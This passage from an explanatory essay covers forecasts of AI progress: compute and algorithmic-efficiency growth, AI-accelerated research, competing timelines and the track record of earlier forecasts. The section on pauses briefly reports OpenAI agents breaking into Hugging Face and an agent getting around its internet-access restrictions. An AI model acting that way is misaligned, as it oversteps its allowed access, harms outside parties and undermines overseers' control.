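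When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded one in 49% of simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and Davidson's debate with Epoch is about a shortage of that compute. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result. How fast AI systems become cheaper to run may therefore matter more than how quickly they learn new research tasks.

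### What AI researchers could do to the trend

Feedback can raise the growth rate even when it is too weak to sustain an acceleration. If *f* is the strength of the loop through AI and the return to research is 1, the model of Cunningham and colleagues implies a long-run growth rate for effective compute of

*G* = *G*₀ / (1 − *f*).

*G*₀ is the rate that growth in staff and compute would produce without AI's help, and both rates are on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that *G*₀ halves, from 12x a year to 3.5x:

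| Strength of the loop (*f*) | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI adds nothing) | 3.5x |
| 0.19 (fourfold gain for people, who are a third of research) | 4.6x |
| 0.5 | 12x |
| 0.56 (fourfold gain for all research) | 17x |
| 1 or more | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

At *f* = 0.5, AI exactly replaces the growth lost to the slowdown in staff and compute, so the old trend continues and extending past results gives the right forecast. If the loop is stronger, with *f* between 0.5 and 1, progress becomes faster than before but settles at a new rate. If *f* is above 1, progress keeps speeding up until something else runs short, such as compute for experiments or tasks that AI can do.

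If AI is already helping this much, progress should have sped up. If AI's help caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured inside Anthropic, and the growth rate has settled, *f* is 1 − 1/1.9 = 0.47. But Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals and probably training larger models, both of which would make the true value lower. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal data also suggests a lower value. However, *f* could be higher than 0.47 if the loop's full effect hasn't yet appeared.

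AI might instead help a lot with a few kinds of research and very little with the rest. It is best at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and with few resources, such as making a training program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. Once AI has made such improvements, progress depends on harder work, such as inventing new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary spurts of growth. In the table, *f* would rise for a while and then fall back towards zero, leaving effective compute growing at about 3.5x a year.

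A spurt of this kind and the start of a lasting acceleration would look much the same at first. AI's contribution is also hard to isolate while compute and staff are still growing quickly. The clearest evidence of it would be algorithmic efficiency continuing to rise at the same rate after growth in compute and staff slowed.

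## Turning slower inputs into a capability forecast

To predict when a slowdown will happen, a forecaster needs a rule that connects growth in the inputs to growth in what AI systems can do. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues proposed a simple rule in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so 2x a year is half of 4x a year.

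### Why the horizon might follow compute

The first assumption is that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by *ε*%. The horizon's growth rate is then

*g_Y* = *ε* (*g_C* + *g_A*).

The second assumption is that experimental compute *E* is the only thing that limits research on algorithms. By the Jones equation, efficiency then grows in the long run at (*λ/β*) *g_E*. If a laboratory also splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, *g_C* and *g_E* both equal the growth rate of the total, *g*, and

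*g_Y* = *ε* (1 + *λ/β*) *g*.

This relationship is proportional only if *ε* stays constant as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does, since both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

They estimate *ε* at 0.454. If training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3.5x, effective compute grows 14x and the horizon grows

14^0.454 = 3.3x a year,

which is a doubling every seven months. The 3.5x is simply the rate that makes the equation fit METR's data, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x, though it is close to the older estimate of 3x from pretraining loss. If compute growth fell to 2x a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to 1.9x and the horizon would double every 14 months.

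### The Llama and Qwen test

If *ε* is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the balance between data and parameters changed with size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised R² to 0.949.

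The test supports the first assumption over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it can't support the second because algorithms don't change within a family. In the example above, training compute accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute (ln 4 / ln 14 = 53%), so the rest of the forecast depends on the untested second assumption.

### A delay of four to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the plain trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

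The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts further behind, so models have to cover more of the distance after compute growth has slowed. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. The result also depends on the small flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. When the team allowed *ε* to fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

A forecaster can't tell from two steady trends whether one causes the other. OpenAI's spending and staff also grew rapidly over these years, and a forecaster could have used either in place of compute and found a similar relationship. The team considered staff in an appendix and estimated that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% if hiring continued. If algorithmic progress didn't need more compute at all, and efficiency kept growing 3.5x a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon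 growth by only about a quarter.

### The horizon sped up and compute did not

Later data can test the rule. In the team's figures for OpenAI, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. According to the latest report, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows 10x a year, so if the rule holds, compute should also be growing about 10x a year.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x a year and Anthropic's perhaps 5x, allowing for cheaper chips. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

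Something other than the quantity of compute must therefore have lengthened the horizon. Two candidates are the shift to RL and AI systems' help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that this help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Each further doubling of the horizon may also take less effective compute than the last, because a model that can do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills it needs for longer ones.

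The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the 80% horizon was three hours in September 2026, doubles every four months until the end of 2028, and compute growth then halves. (The possible fall in chip supply growth from 2.5x to 1.56x a year is about a halving.) The table shows when models would reach tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or one working year.

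| Effect of halving compute growth | Doubling time from 2029 | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None, because AI research labour makes up the loss | 4 months | October 2029 |
| Training slows but algorithms improve as before | 5.4 months | Early 2030 |
| Horizon growth halves | 8 months | August 2030 |
| Horizon growth halves and the extra speed since 2024 also disappears | 14 months | October 2031 |

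On these assumptions, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks around August 2028, before the slowdown starts. Most of the original seven-year delay came from the slow trend up to 2028. Proportionality could still roughly describe the effect of a future slowdown, but the dates the team derived from it in 2025 now look far too late.

The dates also depend on which tasks the forecast covers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same tasks, it predicts a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

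### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, includes a feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Its model starts from projections of compute and human research labour, both of which grow more slowly over time. These inputs raise effective compute, which makes AI systems better at coding and at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Better systems then add to research effort, and if the feedback is strong enough, progress can keep speeding up while compute growth slows.

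The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until 2026, the group used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so in August it added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

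A simplified version of the last method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log 19 / log 2 = 21 months,

or until about May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

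All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Intuition also explains some of their disagreements. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland differ on when an automated coder will arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason apart from the model's explicit parameters is how soon each feels that progress in coding agents will lead to one.

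The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its forecasts much more after METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

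| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 (median) |

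### How much the METR report can support

The last date in the table is the least secure. Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as showing that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the speedup and took their median. This is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome has occurred. But a result this surprising is also evidence that the model is wrong, and if it is, the remaining simulations may be a poor guide to 2027. The forecasters looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

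The 1.7x is uncertain. METR measured an acceleration of 1.9x, and AI's effect is 1.7x if it caused 80% of the extra 0.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the same 80% would make AI's effect 1.3x. Across different methods of analysis, METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

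Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster.

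METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd's forecast for 80,000 Hours is less formal and leaves more room for AI research labour to disappoint. He expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 whether AI can sustain its own progress as growth in the inputs slows, and he gives very rough probabilities for three outcomes, assuming no major pause:

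| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years | 40% |
| Medium | It doesn't arrive by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but it still arrives before 2036 | 30% |
| Long and others | AI masters well-defined tasks but not long, ill-defined work, or something else delays it | 30% |

Todd argues that the chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls substantially if AI doesn't reach this point before growth in the inputs slows. His probabilities are too rough to show how large the fall is, and he says each could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2028, his 40% chance works out at about 20% a year. He puts half of the remaining 60% between 2029 and 2035, which works out at 9% a year if no breakthrough has happened yet. If the fast scenario lasts one year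 longer, the two rates are 15% and 11%.

One of his arguments for the fast scenario is that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept more than tripling every year, it would reach around $10 trillion in four years. He thinks that much revenue would probably require AI that can do most remote work. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, and revenue can grow that fast only if the models keep improving.

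### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025) is probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon, according to 80,000 Hours. Erdil expects AI to transform society, but over a period closer to 30 years. He doubts that AI systems can greatly accelerate research without more compute for experiments. He also thinks that models still lack several abilities that ordinary jobs require, such as staying coherent over long projects, and that gaining them will take much more compute.

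Slower growth in compute can mean waiting decades for the missing abilities. A thousandfold increase in compute takes five years at 4x a year, but almost 16 years at 1.56x. If the abilities need two such increases and most of the growth happens at the slower rate, they arrive around the middle of the century.

Events since 2025 have weakened part of this case. Agents have become far better at long software tasks with far less than a thousandfold increase in compute, and METR's results suggest that AI already speeds up research at one company. But both findings concern tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to check. Erdil's longer dates remain plausible if messier work needs a different kind of progress.

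### Which assumptions separate the forecasts

All four forecasts expect compute growth to slow eventually. They differ mainly on what AI can contribute to research before and after that happens.

| Forecast | AI's contribution to research | Milestone and date |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | No effect beyond what experimental compute allows | Month-long software tasks at 50% success in 2033 |
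| Lifland and colleagues | Already large, and strong enough to speed progress further | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |
| Todd | May arrive in time to offset slower inputs | Transformative AI before 2036, 70% |
| Erdil | Limited by compute and missing abilities | Broad automation in decades |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts use different milestones. A model could complete month-long software tasks years before it could replace a company's researchers, and it could replace them before it could do most office jobs. Whitfill and colleagues could therefore be wrong about software tasks while Erdil is right about the wider economy.

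A slowdown in one laboratory's compute growth would help show which assumption is right. If its algorithmic progress slowed almost in proportion, the feedback would be weaker than the AI Futures Project's November forecast requires. No leading laboratory has yet had a slowdown long enough to test this.

### Wars, crashes and deliberate pauses

Each of these forecasts assumes that companies can keep building. Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's spending plans as given. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Todd excludes a major pause from his probabilities and says that a conflict over Taiwan, an economic crisis or a regulatory crackdown could delay larger training runs by several years.

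A war over Taiwan would slow the inputs most abruptly. In a note, Todd cites a Metaculus forecast from February 2025 of a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. He expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips. Laboratories could still use the chips they had, and he thinks new American factories might restore some supply within a couple of years. A financial crash could instead drive away the investors who cover the laboratories' losses.

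Readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2028 if nothing interrupts development, and there is a 25% chance of an interruption long enough to rule out reaching it by then. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

By 2026, AI companies were deliberately pausing some training. OpenAI paused RL training of models intended for release for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its disclosure in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI went further and announced a pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, after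 an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic's pause did not stop its other training. It finished runs for new internal models in August–September and again in September–October, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company's measured progress was about twice its historical rate at the time, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for the industry to slow down.

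It is less clear whether OpenAI's September pause is over. A personal newsletter, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that OpenAI published a system card on 17 November and has rated a model called Astra 6.2 as High for AI self-improvement. This suggests that development has progressed, but it is weak evidence that training has resumed, because OpenAI could have trained the model before the pause.

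Pauses this short have little effect on a forecast. A laboratory that stops training for a month keeps its chips, receives new ones and can continue much of its research, so it loses at most a month. If one company paused for long, its competitors would take the lead and the best available models would keep improving. The forecast dates would move by years only if most of the leading laboratories stopped together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

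Forecasts can make a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If their forecast convinced governments and companies to pause, the milestone would probably arrive later than predicted, and its absence in 2027 would be weak evidence against their model.

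## How earlier forecasts of this kind fared

Some forecasts based on the drivers of AI progress are now old enough to check. Such a forecast can be wrong about how fast the inputs grow, how much those inputs raise test scores, or how much useful work a given score represents.

### CSET's forecast that compute would become unaffordable

In their CSET report *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from an OpenAI analysis in which the compute used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. They calculated the cost of this compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.64e19 FLOP. If the trend continued, a single run would cost more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most.

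With compute growing 11.5x a year, even a tenfold fall in its price would delay the end of the trend by only 11 months.

The trend did break. If it had continued, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 5e29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as Grok 4. But growth may never have been that fast for long. Already in 2020, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* puts the doubling time since the start of deep learning at six months, or 4x growth a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.2x a year.

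Lohn and Musser expected compute growth to slow rather than stop, but didn't estimate the new rate. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on huge increases in compute, and this part of the forecast fared badly.

Lohn and Musser underestimated how far companies could raise each limit. Their extreme case for spending was the same share of US output as the Apollo programme, or about $450 billion a year. Epoch AI projects that the large cloud companies' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026, though that pays for much more than one model. Lohn and Musser also called coordinating large numbers of chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example of a very large system had 4,480 chips, and xAI later trained Grok 4 on 200,000.

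In *Scaling AI*, a 2023 CSET follow-up, Lohn expected further gains from scale but "sharply diminishing returns". CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* adds that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. This looked right for a while, but Grok 4 later used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about 3.2x a year (half an order of magnitude), which together would increase effective compute tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

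He also counted gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by adding an agent scaffold. The forecast depends on these gains, because tenfold growth a year from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 would multiply effective compute by only about 60,000. Todd puts the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 300,000-fold, so unhobbling would have to supply the remaining factor of five to match it.

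His forecast of total growth has held up better than his forecasts for each driver. If training compute had grown 3.2x a year, as he predicted, the best models of late 2025 would have used about 18 times as much as GPT-4, but most used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Yet GPT-5's scores imply that effective compute had grown about 13x a year since GPT-4, because RL and longer reasoning made up for the smaller training runs.

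Aschenbrenner was right that unhobbling would matter. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay, and coding agents became widely useful in early 2026. But researchers have no standard measure of unhobbling, so a forecaster can use it to explain almost any shortfall in the other two drivers.

*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name after two years. It rated three as on track, including the growth of effective compute. It rated one as wrong: he had expected open models to fade as companies kept their algorithms secret, but the best ones were only three to six months behind. The other four, including AGI by 2027, were still open or too early to grade. OpenAI has since claimed to have an AI research intern, but it still works under human direction,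 so it falls short of the researcher he predicted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March, *How did Leopold do?* (2026) called this his clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion in August. But if the prediction was for a single company, Anthropic was still about a third short in the third quarter.

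### Todd's forecast for FrontierMath

In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. 80,000 Hours reports that the benchmark was already saturated in September 2026, more than three years before he expected a score of 97%.

FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, and Todd doesn't say which he meant. If he meant the main set, his forecast failed within months, because the best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025. The September result was on the hardest tier.

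The problems also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. The errors can't explain the whole miss, though, because a model that solved every unaffected problem would have scored 58% even if the others had been impossible to get right.

80,000 Hours doesn't give the calculation behind the forecast. Todd had expected companies to scale up RL enormously, and they did, so he probably misjudged how much this would raise scores.

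### AI 2027 against 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that progress on its quantitative predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

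That figure averages over categories, such as benchmarks, compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on pace. The largest training run may be the exception, since the group doubted that any leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

Predictions about capability were less accurate. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

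The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group wrote the scenario before METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's 2027 events would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues had pushed their dates later after one year of results, but after the next year's results, in November 2026, they again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

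### Judgemental forecasts

Many forecasters rely on judgement rather than an explicit model of the drivers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey around the start of 2025. The starting benchmark scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 where it held the record.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
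|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Smaller groups also came close on FrontierMath. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a group of 22 people forecast a top score of 42.4% in response to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

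The survey's forecasts were much less accurate on revenue. Its starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue.

These respondents weren't typical forecasters. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected AGI, meaning machines that outperform workers at every task, by 2030. Respondents who expected AGI later did about as well on the benchmarks, even though expecting it soon is an advantage in years of rapid progress. A forecaster's date for AGI was therefore a poor predictor of their accuracy over one year.

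The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts on AI, has concluded that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. It based this judgement on recent benchmark results because the panel's long-range forecasts can't be scored yet.

According to the two-year scorecard, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The scorecard estimates that expert medians moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, though it mixes groups that define AGI differently. Such a large shift suggests that the earlier dates were too late, but some Metaculus medians have since moved later.

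### Where the errors came from

Forecasts of inputs did best when they extended a measured trend, as AI 2027 did for compute. Josh You was also right, at least for some companies, that RL compute could soon catch up with pretraining. Forecasts that a particular limit would slow growth have tended to be too pessimistic. CSET's report, Edelman and Ho's lead-time forecast and Epoch's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 all underestimated growth in the first years. The limits may still be real, since some of the forecast dates are years away.

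Underestimating the growth of algorithmic efficiency caused a larger error. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when someone would pay for it. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review, which found that she was close on spending and the price of compute but expected efficiency to grow 30% a year, when it actually grew 200%. Over five years, efficiency would rise 3.7-fold at the rate she expected and 243-fold at the actual rate.

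Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Lohn and Musser cited a similar figure, a 25-fold reduction between 2012 and 2018 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, or 1.7x a year. Alexander's explanation is that developers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on such a simple task, while harder tasks left more room for improvement. The error in this one number was enough to make the forecast wrong, even though Cotra's model had many other parts.

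Forecasts of benchmark scores from inputs erred in both directions. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was far too low, while those of AI 2027 and the survey's respondents for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Making every prediction more aggressive therefore wouldn't correct both errors.

Scores have been an even less reliable guide to useful work. AI 2027's figures for 2026 show how far the two can separate:

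| Measure | AI 2027, by the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | 1.9x | 1.7x (Anthropic, as Lifland and colleagues read METR's data) |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 working weeks | About 3 hours (September, older tasks) |

The time horizon is 40 times shorter than in the group's model, or 5.3 doublings behind, yet revenue is ahead of the model and the research speed-up is close to it. The 1.7x speed-up is uncertain, but the revenue figure alone shows that AI systems became commercially valuable at a much shorter time horizon than the group expected. Even a forecaster who had known the time horizon in advance would have needed a better way to estimate economic value from it.

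### A small and selective record

There are too few of these forecasts to give a reliable error rate. Most of the recent ones also cover the same two or three years, so a single development, such as the success of reasoning models, can make several look right or wrong at once.

The grading isn't fully independent either. The AI 2027 team graded its own forecasts, and both evaluations of Aschenbrenner relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for research or analysis. According to the scorecard, concrete, numerical predictions are also the easiest to grade, which leaves out many strategic claims that may matter more.

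People also tend to remember the most striking hits and misses. If 20 forecasters each name a different year for AGI, one of them may look prescient even if all 20 were guessing. A complete record is a better guide. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it's hard to judge skill from a 48% hit rate without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

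Stating probabilities in advance solves that problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task in each of five areas by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Five tasks at each level are still very few. If the tasks were independent and the probabilities exactly right, AI would do all five of the likelier ones only about a third of the time.
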